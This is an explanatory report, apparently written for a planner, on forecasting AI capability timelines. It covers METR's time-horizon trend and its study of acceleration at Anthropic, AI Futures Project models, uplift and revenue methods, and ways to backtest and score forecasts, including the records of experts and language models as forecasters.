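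In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview seemed to be a candidate for a second break in the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asked whether its scores on Anthropic's internal version of the index were a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. But Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index. One model's scores on two similar indices were not enough to settle the question.

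### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR published much better evidence on 5 November 2026, in the study of Anthropic that led the AI Futures Project to revise its model. METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On the company's internal index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), gaining about as much in one year as in the previous two.

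According to extracts quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents, and METR also held about 15 interviews. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

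METR estimated a larger acceleration than the 1.7 times reported in an earlier Anthropic document, for Claude Haiku 5.5, because it could include newer, unreleased models. (The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 is for something else, the part of the speed-up caused by AI.) Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* thezvi concedes that with public models alone, one could still argue that capabilities jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise grew at an unchanged rate. The newest part of the trend therefore depends on a few models that outsiders can't test.

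METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current speedup to AI-assisted research, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. This attribution is much less certain than the acceleration itself. Infobae reports that employees in informal polls estimated the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI makes half of a project's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

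METR also warned that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to the normal rate look like an acceleration. Members of METR's team disagreed about some of the evidence.

Outsiders can't resolve these doubts, because Anthropic redacted so much of the roughly 100-page report. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

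### More inputs, or better use of AI?

Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster-growing inputs, such as spending, probably account for much of the speed-up. They don't settle how much AI itself contributed.

Both this finding and METR's may be right, although they seem to conflict. Training compute is only one input, and a company can also hire more researchers, run more experiments or buy more training data. METR's finding is also about how fast compute grows. On an index like Epoch AI's, ability rises in a straight line when compute grows by the same factor every year, so even very fast growth in compute can't explain an acceleration unless that factor increases.

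The two explanations may also overlap. When Anthropic pays to run thousands of AI agents on its research, an economist can count the cost as an input while METR counts the work as AI assistance. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would have to estimate how much progress the same money would have bought without AI agents, and the published evidence doesn't allow that estimate.

Another explanation, from Naam, is that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Suppose the best models across all companies gain 14 points a year, and Anthropic had been improving at the same pace. If it began the year seven points behind and finished level, it gained 21 points, 1.5 times its usual gain. For catching up to explain the whole 1.9-fold increase, Anthropic would have had to start almost 13 points, or about eleven months, behind. Catching up could therefore account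 for part of the increase, but probably not all of it.

The planner should treat the study as strong evidence that Anthropic sped up on tasks that are easy to check, but as weaker evidence about the whole industry, whose best public models were still close to their post-2024 trend in September. She can't yet apply a factor of 1.9 to her own trend in METR's time horizons, but she should give a faster rate more weight than she did in the summer.

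### What to do when a break seems likely

The planner should decide how to respond before the next result comes in. The thresholds below are a reasonable starting point if she assumes a 5% chance that the trend will break before each model.

| Probability of a break | Change to the forecast | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Under one third | Keep the main growth rate, but include the new rate at its estimated probability, which widens the range | Software |
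| One third to 80% | Show dates for both rates; re-estimate the noise, the growth rates and the weights on the curves from the whole data set | A person checks the data |
| Over 80%, with support from a second measure | Use the new rate as the main estimate and keep the old one as an alternative | A person approves the change |

In the earlier example, one high result gave a 12% probability that the growth rate had doubled. At that level, she keeps February 2029 as her main date for 2,000-hour tasks, but adds that a doubled rate would bring it forward to August 2027.

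After a second high result, the probability is 89%. Her estimate of the new rate rests on only two models, so the 95% interval for the doubling time is about 50 to 96 days, and the milestone could come any time from spring 2027 to spring 2028. She should move her forecast earlier but keep a range of at least a year until more models arrive, even if a single line through the new points looks convincing.

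The second measure should come from different tasks, preferably real work, and from a different organisation if possible. Naam points out that the length of research tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

Whatever the probability, the software should stop and flag a result for human review if the test version or scoring rule has changed, if a model is near the top of the test's range, or if the evidence comes from unreleased models. METR found in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as its test ran out of tasks that were hard for models, so a break that appears near the top of the range may disappear under another reasonable curve. The reviewer should refit the trend without the newest model and with the old test version, where the data exist. She should also apply the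 same thresholds to slowdowns, and check whether a company has deliberately paused training before concluding that progress has become harder.

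## Turning a trend into dates for milestones

A trend gives the score that AI models will probably reach by a certain date, but a planner's strategy depends on events, such as a company handing all its coding to AI. To estimate when an event will happen, she needs a rule for matching it to a score, and this rule is often more uncertain than the trend.

Suppose she wants to estimate when the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's milestone for the full automation of coding, will arrive. She guesses that it requires a time horizon between one working month and ten working years. At 131 days per doubling, the trend reaches the two ends of that range two and a half years apart. By comparison, her date for 2,000-hour tasks varies by about 15 months across METR's 95% interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days.

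The required time horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is around 20 times as long on easy-to-check coding tasks as on METR's suite. The author had expected a factor of about four. On randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies, the time horizon seems to be a half to a third as long as on METR's suite. The same AI's time horizon could therefore be 40 to 60 times as long on the easy-to-check tasks as on the internal ones, a gap equal to about two years of progress at the planner's rate. The internal tasks are closest to the work an Automated Coder would have to do.

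### From coding to research

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, is the most complete public example of a rule for turning a trend into milestone dates. It measures capability in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so it rises when developers use more chips or improve their software.

The simulation starts with coding. As AI takes over more of it, researchers can run experiments faster. The experiments lead to better algorithms, which raise effective compute, and the next AI can take over still more coding. When AI can do all of the coding, the simulation has reached the Automated Coder milestone.

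At that stage, people still choose research directions and interpret experiments, a skill the group calls research taste. When AI matches the best human researcher at this too, the simulation reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, and AI can do all AI research by itself. Whether progress keeps accelerating after that depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In some simulated futures, superintelligence follows within months, and in others the acceleration fades until companies have more chips. A chip shortage also limits the earlier speedup from AI coding, because faster coding doesn't help a researcher who is waiting for computing time.

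Forecasters can easily count AI's contribution to progress twice, because today's measured progress already includes it. Until August 2026 the model treated the current pace as if humans alone had produced it, so it underestimated how much growth in effective compute each gain in time horizon required. The AI Futures Project corrected this error because it would have made the simulations reach the Automated Coder milestone too early once AI's help was no longer negligible.

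### When each doubling is easier than the last

The original model set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. The result depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. The forecasters argue that it should be, because AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, and an exponential trend never reaches infinity.

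The pseudonymous blogger titotal attacked this idea in a June 2025 critique of the model behind AI 2027, the scenario the group had published that April. In one version of that model, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only ten times as long as the first.

With the planner's January data and a first doubling of 131 days, the faster curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 1,310 days, in September 2029. It reaches 2,000-hour tasks in March 2028, compared with February 2029 on the exponential curve. If the best model in January had a time horizon of 32 minutes instead of 320, the exponential forecast for 2,000-hour tasks would be 14 months later, but the faster curve's forecast would be only five months later. The faster curve would still reach an infinite time horizon in September 2029, because that date doesn't depend on the time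 horizon METR measured in January.

titotal objected that a forecast like this comes mostly from the assumed shape of the curve, and that the curve fitted METR's past results poorly. The forecasters kept faster-than-exponential growth in their new model, for the reason above, but users can switch it off. They rebuilt the part about how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and this accounts for much of the three-to-five-year delay in their dates. Lifland has also conceded some ground on the old model's output. It gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, while he personally said 2030 because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks more right.

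The new model is still very sensitive to the shape of the curve. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a METR research note from February 2026, Thomas Kwa points to a single parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Changing it can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate this parameter precisely.

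### A model with eight parameters

Kwa built an alternative that has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons at all. It has two main equations:

f = σ(v(log CS − log E))

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

Here f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, C is compute and S is software efficiency, so CS is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly that share rises. The second equation gives S′, the rate at which software improves. L is human labour, α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find.

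People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks, the effect is the same as doubling the human labour, and if it does 99%, the same as multiplying it by 100. Research speeds up much less because it also needs compute. With compute fixed, research speed is proportional to labour raised to the power α, which is between about 0.1 and 0.35 in Kwa's ranges. If α is 0.2, 100 times the labour makes research about 2.5 times as fast.

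In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research tasks in 2032. Kwa made several deliberately conservative assumptions, such as that AI never reaches 100% of the tasks and that the time horizon trend contributes no faster-than-exponential growth.

The dates depend far more on v, the link between capability and automation, than on most of the other parameters. Under Kwa's range for v, effective compute must grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 for AI to go from being able to do half of the tasks to 73% of them. In the model, effective compute initially grows about 13-fold a year, with software contributing a factor of 5 and chips a factor of 2.6. If that rate held, and AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026 (the middle of Kwa's range), the date when it could do 99% would depend on v as follows.

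| Growth in effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% | 99% of tasks |
|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | January 2029 |
| 17-fold | September 2031 |
| 67-fold | May 2034 |

This rough version leaves out the feedback from automation and the slower growth in chips that Kwa expects after 2029. It holds the growth of effective compute fixed, and the dates still differ by more than five years.

Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. His model is a useful check on whether the extra complexity changes the results, but only a weak check on the dates, because he built it in about 15 hours and took many of its parameter ranges from other timelines models. The two models also use different milestones, since an Automated Coder doesn't have to be able to do the rest of AI research.

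### Using coding uplift and revenue

The coding uplift and revenue methods that the AI Futures Project added in August are other ways to set the effective compute an Automated Coder needs. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives software engineers no speed-up, so the group tracks (uplift − 1) and assumes that it grows exponentially. A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers:

months = doubling time × log₂((milestone uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

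Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a milestone at an uplift of 20. (Uplift − 1) then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. If the count starts in August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Milestone uplift | Months | Date |
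|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The milestone value has little effect on the forecast date. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the date by less than four months. This insensitivity is the method's main advantage over time horizons.

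However, the current uplift is very uncertain. The figures of 1.04 and 1.2 come from a METR study of developers, and METR thinks they are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 comes from an internal Anthropic survey in April, and the forecasters think employees probably overestimate their own gains. The dates calculated from 1.04 and 4 are more than two and a half years apart.

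The doubling time has a similar problem. Anthropic's surveys went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which gives a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Lifland and colleagues mention in a footnote that the 1.25 is a median among people selected as top users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean. If the comparable earlier figure had been 1.5, the doubling time would be almost five months after the same correction. Kokotajlo's choice of five months therefore looks reasonable, though he made it partly out of respect for colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

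Later surveys show that the formula can go badly wrong when the answers aren't adjusted. In METR's November study, Anthropic's employees reported a 12-fold productivity gain, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. With a present uplift of 12, the formula would put the Automated Coder only four months away, in March 2027. The surveys covered employees' work in general, not just coding.

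The other new method relates the leading AI company's annualized revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters guess how much a company would earn if it had just built an Automated Coder, then read off the corresponding score. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expect growth to slow soon to five to seven times a year. At sixfold growth, a revenue guess that is ten times too high delays the forecast date by about 15 months. Revenue can also rise without any gain in capability, for example when a company uses more of its chips to serve customers.

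### Three anchors, one simulation

The three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates for the Automated Coder. He had guessed the parameters without working out the results, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift parameters.

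Even if the three methods are unbiased, they are far from independent. Each one only helps set how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and the same simulation then calculates when AI will reach that level. All three therefore rely on the same assumptions about chips, software progress and the feedback from AI-assisted research. They also share an estimate of present coding uplift, which calibrates how the model combines human and AI labour. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which supplied the surveys and revenue figures and whose models have some of the longest time horizons METR has measured.

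Suppose the error of each method has a standard deviation of 12 months. If the errors were independent, the average of the three dates would have a standard deviation of about 7 months. If the errors had a correlation of 0.7, it would be almost 11 months, so the second and third methods would add little.

The agreement is some evidence that Kokotajlo hasn't badly misjudged one of the thresholds, but almost no evidence about whether the shared simulation is right. A planner can test how much the methods share by assuming slower chip growth or weaker feedback, then checking whether all three dates move together. Agreement would be stronger evidence if a different person set the parameters for each method, using data from a different company and without seeing the others' results.

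### Revisions from December to November

The next table sorts the group's main changes. The dates are medians for the Automated Coder unless it says otherwise.

| Revision | New data | New parameter values | New structure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Recent time horizons | Set afresh for the new model | Rebuilt model of how AI speeds up AI research | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 |
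| April 2026 | METR's new task suite and three more AI models | Shorter doubling time; Kokotajlo also cut the required time horizon | None | Kokotajlo mid 2028, Lifland mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Evidence on uplift, revenue and research taste | Lifland assumed faster gains in research taste | Uplift and revenue methods; software gains help only after a new training run | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
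| November 2026 | METR's study of Anthropic | No firm conclusion | Several simple extrapolations alongside the old model | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 |

In August the forecasters also specified that their dates assume nobody deliberately slows AI down. Some of them had not assumed this consistently before, so part of any change in their dates since April could come from the clarified definition.

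The forecasters also adjusted these medians using their own judgement after running the simulations. In August, Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he cut to 60% because its forecast seemed overconfident. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. His 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030.

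The AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 that surprised the forecasters in November concerned the part of the model that all three methods share. Lifland and colleagues filtered the model's simulations to match that speed-up, which gave February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date was later because the remaining simulations were accelerating more slowly. They also tried several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent gains in research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for parameter uncertainty. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI had automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating employees' estimates of their uplift gave mid-2028.

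Most of these methods again depend on METR's study or on Anthropic's figures about itself, so their agreement on 2027 or 2028 should not make us much more confident in those dates. All the forecasters concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The figure of 1.7 matters because research speeds up far less than labour does. In Kwa's equation with an α of 0.2, AI would have to multiply effective labour by 14 to make software research 1.7 times as fast, which would mean AI already does about 93% of the research tasks. A speed-up of 1.3 would require only 73%. With an α of 0.35, the shares fall to 78% and 53%.

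The lower speed-up is quite possible. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of the extra progress, as METR tentatively guessed, a total acceleration of 1.4 implies an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.3.

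Outside observers have mostly accepted the direction of the revision but not always its size. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks people should have revised their dates months earlier, and asks why they were so sensitive to one report. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. METR says much of the material Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

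A planner who adopts these dates should move her own forecast earlier, but she should also run it with an AI-driven speed-up of 1.3 and show both results. For every revision, she should save the milestone's definition, the model's output and any later adjustment separately, so that a year later she can tell whether her date moved because of new evidence, a change of opinion or a different milestone.

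## Testing the forecasts and combining them with others

The planner won't know for months or years whether her milestone dates are right. Meanwhile, she can test her method on past data, where the outcomes are known, and score its short-range forecasts as new models come out. Experts and language models also make forecasts about AI, and she can use their track records to decide how much weight to give their forecasts.

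### Running a backtest

A backtest puts a method in the position of a past forecaster who couldn't see what came next. The procedure is a loop:

1. Freeze a past vintage of the data.
2. Forecast the next result from those data alone, with a range.
3. Reveal the actual result.
4. Score the forecast.
5. Move the date forward, add the result to the data and start again.

In one round of this loop, the December forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 was about six and a half hours and the measured value was 12 hours, so the forecast was 0.87 doublings too low.

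A backtest can also mislead if the planner chooses her settings using data from after the test date. If she starts her trend in 2024 because that line fits 2026 well, and then tests it on 2025, the trend will look more accurate than it is. She should set the starting year and the noise levels using only data from before each test date. If she compares several methods, part of the best one's lead will be due to luck, so she should hold back the last few results from the comparison and score the best method on those.

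### Scoring a forecast that has a range

Coverage is the share of results that fall inside the stated intervals. About eight in ten results should fall inside a forecaster's 80% intervals, but checking this takes many results. With ten forecasts, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals will contain six or fewer of the results about one time in eight.

Coverage also rewards vagueness, since an interval from one minute to a million hours will always contain the result. A proper score avoids this problem, because a forecaster gets the best average score by stating what she really believes. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) suits time horizons:

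CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the result, X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast, and E is the average over many draws. The score is the average distance between the draws and the result, minus a term that grows with the forecast's width. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the December forecaster had given a normal distribution centered on 6.5 hours, with a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings. Random draws from that distribution would differ from the actual result by 0.94 doublings on average. Half the average distance between two draws is 0.39, and subtracting this from 0.94 gives a score of 0.55. The table compares this score with those for other standard deviations.

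| Standard deviation | 80% interval | Score if the result is 6.5 hours | Score if the result is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single number) | none | 0 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 doublings | 5.0 to 8.5 hours | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 doublings | 3.5 to 12.2 hours | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 doublings | 1.7 to 25 hours | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The widest forecast did no better than the 0.7 forecast on the surprising result, and it would have done much worse on an ordinary result.

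Forecasters often grade predictions on yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Giving 70% to an event that happens scores 0.09, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

### Baselines a complex model must beat

A complex model should forecast more accurately than simple rules before anyone relies on it. One simple rule is to assume that nothing changes. In December, that rule would have put Opus 4.6 at 4.8 hours, 1.3 doublings too low, so the trend was more accurate.

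*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares simple rules for forecasting benchmark scores. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, repeating the most recent score gave an average error 45% smaller than using the mean of all past scores. With monthly data, every method that modelled the trend did even better.

Human forecasters often fail to beat simple rules. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments). According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers, and individual forecasters didn't beat either a forecast of "no change" or an extrapolation of the current trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favours such rules.

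A forecast of "no change" is too easy to beat when the time horizon doubles every few months. The planner should require her state-space model to beat a straight line fitted to the same frozen data, and use the line if the model can't.

### Widening the intervals after a miss

If progress becomes less regular, intervals that used to have the right coverage will be too narrow. Conformal inference sets their width from the forecaster's past errors, without assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution. To make an 80% interval from 20 past errors, she sorts them by size and takes the 16th smallest, because 80% of the errors are no larger than that. The interval extends by that amount on both sides of her next forecast.

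This works as long as future errors resemble past ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, showed how to adjust the width when they don't. The forecaster keeps a working miss rate, α, and changes it after every result:

new α = α + γ(target − miss)

The target is the miss rate she wants, and γ sets the size of each correction. "Miss" is 1 if the result fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. With a target of 0.20 and γ = 0.05, a miss moves α from 0.20 to 0.16. She then uses the 17th smallest of her 20 past errors, the one that 84% of them don't exceed, and the interval widens. A hit would instead move α from 0.20 to 0.21, which narrows the interval slightly if she has enough past errors for one percentage point to change which error she uses. Four hits cancel one miss, so α stops drifting when one result in five is a miss.

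Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. For Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, intervals with a fixed α missed the actual volatility far too often, while the adaptive intervals contained it close to the targeted 90% of the time.

They also proved that the long-run miss rate approaches the target for any sequence of data. After T results, the gap between the two is at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT), where α₁ is the starting value. With the planner's settings, this bound is 17/T. A miss rate can't be more than 80 percentage points above a 20% target, so the bound rules out nothing until the 22nd result, which takes five and a half years at four leading models a year. The bound guarantees a gap of ten points or less only after 170 results, which takes more than 40 years.

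This is a worst case, and α will usually settle sooner, but each correction is small. If the errors are roughly normal, one miss widens the next interval by about 10%. The planner could raise γ to 0.2, but then a single miss would cut α to 0.04 and widen the interval by 60%, even if the miss was bad luck.

The guarantee also covers only the average over time, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as weaker than the usual guarantee. A method could miss every result during a break, offset those misses with years of needlessly wide intervals, and still meet the guarantee. For forecasts five years ahead, the planner won't learn of her first miss for five years. She can use the method for the next model's time horizon, but she has to set the width of her long-range intervals by judgement.

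### Forecasts for the start of 2026

In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* made predictions for January 2026 that the planner can now check. The study compared six methods. Two predict a benchmark score directly, from training compute or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, then convert it to a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. One such measure is Elo, a rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Another is PC-1, the single factor that best summarises a model's scores on several benchmarks.

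Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and tested it on the next, then fitted it to the two oldest and tested it on the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models, where 0.1 means ten percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
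|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The real forecasts used release date and Elo, the second-best combination, because almost every leading model had an Elo rating but not all had the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires.

The outcomes come from Epoch AI's review of a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. In that survey, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, so their median forecasts can go in the same table.

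| Benchmark | Score at time of survey | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | no forecast | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | no forecast | 40% | 40.7% |

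Two benchmarks have two starting scores because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the table shows the scores that Pimpale and colleagues forecast for carefully tuned agents. They also forecast 54% and 55% for a simple agent of their own, but those forecasts can't be tested against record scores, which come from better-tuned agents.

The statistical forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. Together, these errors are somewhat larger than the backtest's 9.5 points, though two results are weak evidence. The backtest used question-and-answer benchmarks, with some test periods as short as two months, while the real forecasts predicted agents' performance almost a year ahead.

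The method's worst forecast was for RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts. Its central date for reaching that score was December 2026, but AI got there about a year earlier, although the final score covers only five of the seven tasks. The 95% interval contained the actual date, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be a strong test. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out the gains from letting models reason for longer, and that it might be too conservative.

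The survey median was much more accurate than a forecast of "no change" on RE-Bench, but only slightly more accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where it missed by 7 points and "no change" would have missed by 9. The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, partly by luck, because forecasts made before o3 were about 30% too low, those made afterwards were about 10% too high, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

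Real-world effects were harder to forecast than benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

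Many respondents also gave 80% intervals. The share that contained the outcome ranged from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified and averaged about 77%, close to the 80% that good calibration would produce. But the survey is closer to seven tests of calibration than to 900, because the 900 or so intervals cover only seven questions. If one company's revenue surprises everyone, more than a hundred intervals can miss the outcome together.

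### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year study. Every month it surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Many of the same people answer each time, so the planner can see how they change their minds as evidence arrives.

The panel's early record on benchmarks is poor. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best model to score 14% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. It solved only 5 of 15 problems, so the score is a noisy measure of ability, but the forecast still missed because experts were asked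 to predict the score itself.

In the spring the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' median implies that the time horizon doubles about every 216 days. With a doubling time of 131 days, it would reach 5.8 hours by December. The experts seem to have expected progress to slow, or to have given little weight to the trend.

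In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI later achieved on four tests, and domain experts gave 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress on these tests. The planner could correct for this by shifting the groups' forecasts earlier, but panelists are also learning from their mistakes, so a correction based on old errors may overshoot.

She also has to check what forecasters were asked. LEAP's results at first included a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) points out that panelists had forecast what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of events. An average answer of 23% could mean a 23% chance that everyone will call progress rapid, or near-certainty that progress will be middling and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. The institute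 corrected the wording, but someone using the original report could have put the number into a plan as the probability of rapid progress.

### Language models as forecasters

In a live tournament in 2023, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than a forecaster who always answers 50%, according to the history in *Foresight Arena* (2026). On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

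In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably drawn level with superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that "level" means statistically indistinguishable, and compares the Cup results to exhibition matches. Its author works with an AI forecasting firm, so he has little reason to understate the results.

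Early claims that models match superforecasters haven't always lasted. In March, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. By April, three had dropped below it as more questions resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the reversal shows that rankings based on few resolved questions can change.

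These contests also tested two forecasts of AI progress. In October 2025 the institute extended a straight line through ForecastBench scores and projected parity with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. It found parity four months before the central date. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass its user community by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In May, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus analyses, still described the bots as nearing the community's accuracy, so the April date was probably a little early. Both simple extrapolations were accurate to within months, but they were tested over less than a year.

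Skill on tournament questions may not carry over to questions about research. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test called CUSP from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. They turned these into 17,429 questions and gave them to six models. The best model, GPT-5.4, was right 79% of the time when picking the method behind an advance from four options. On whether an advance would happen at all, the models were right between 45% and 53% of the time, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%.

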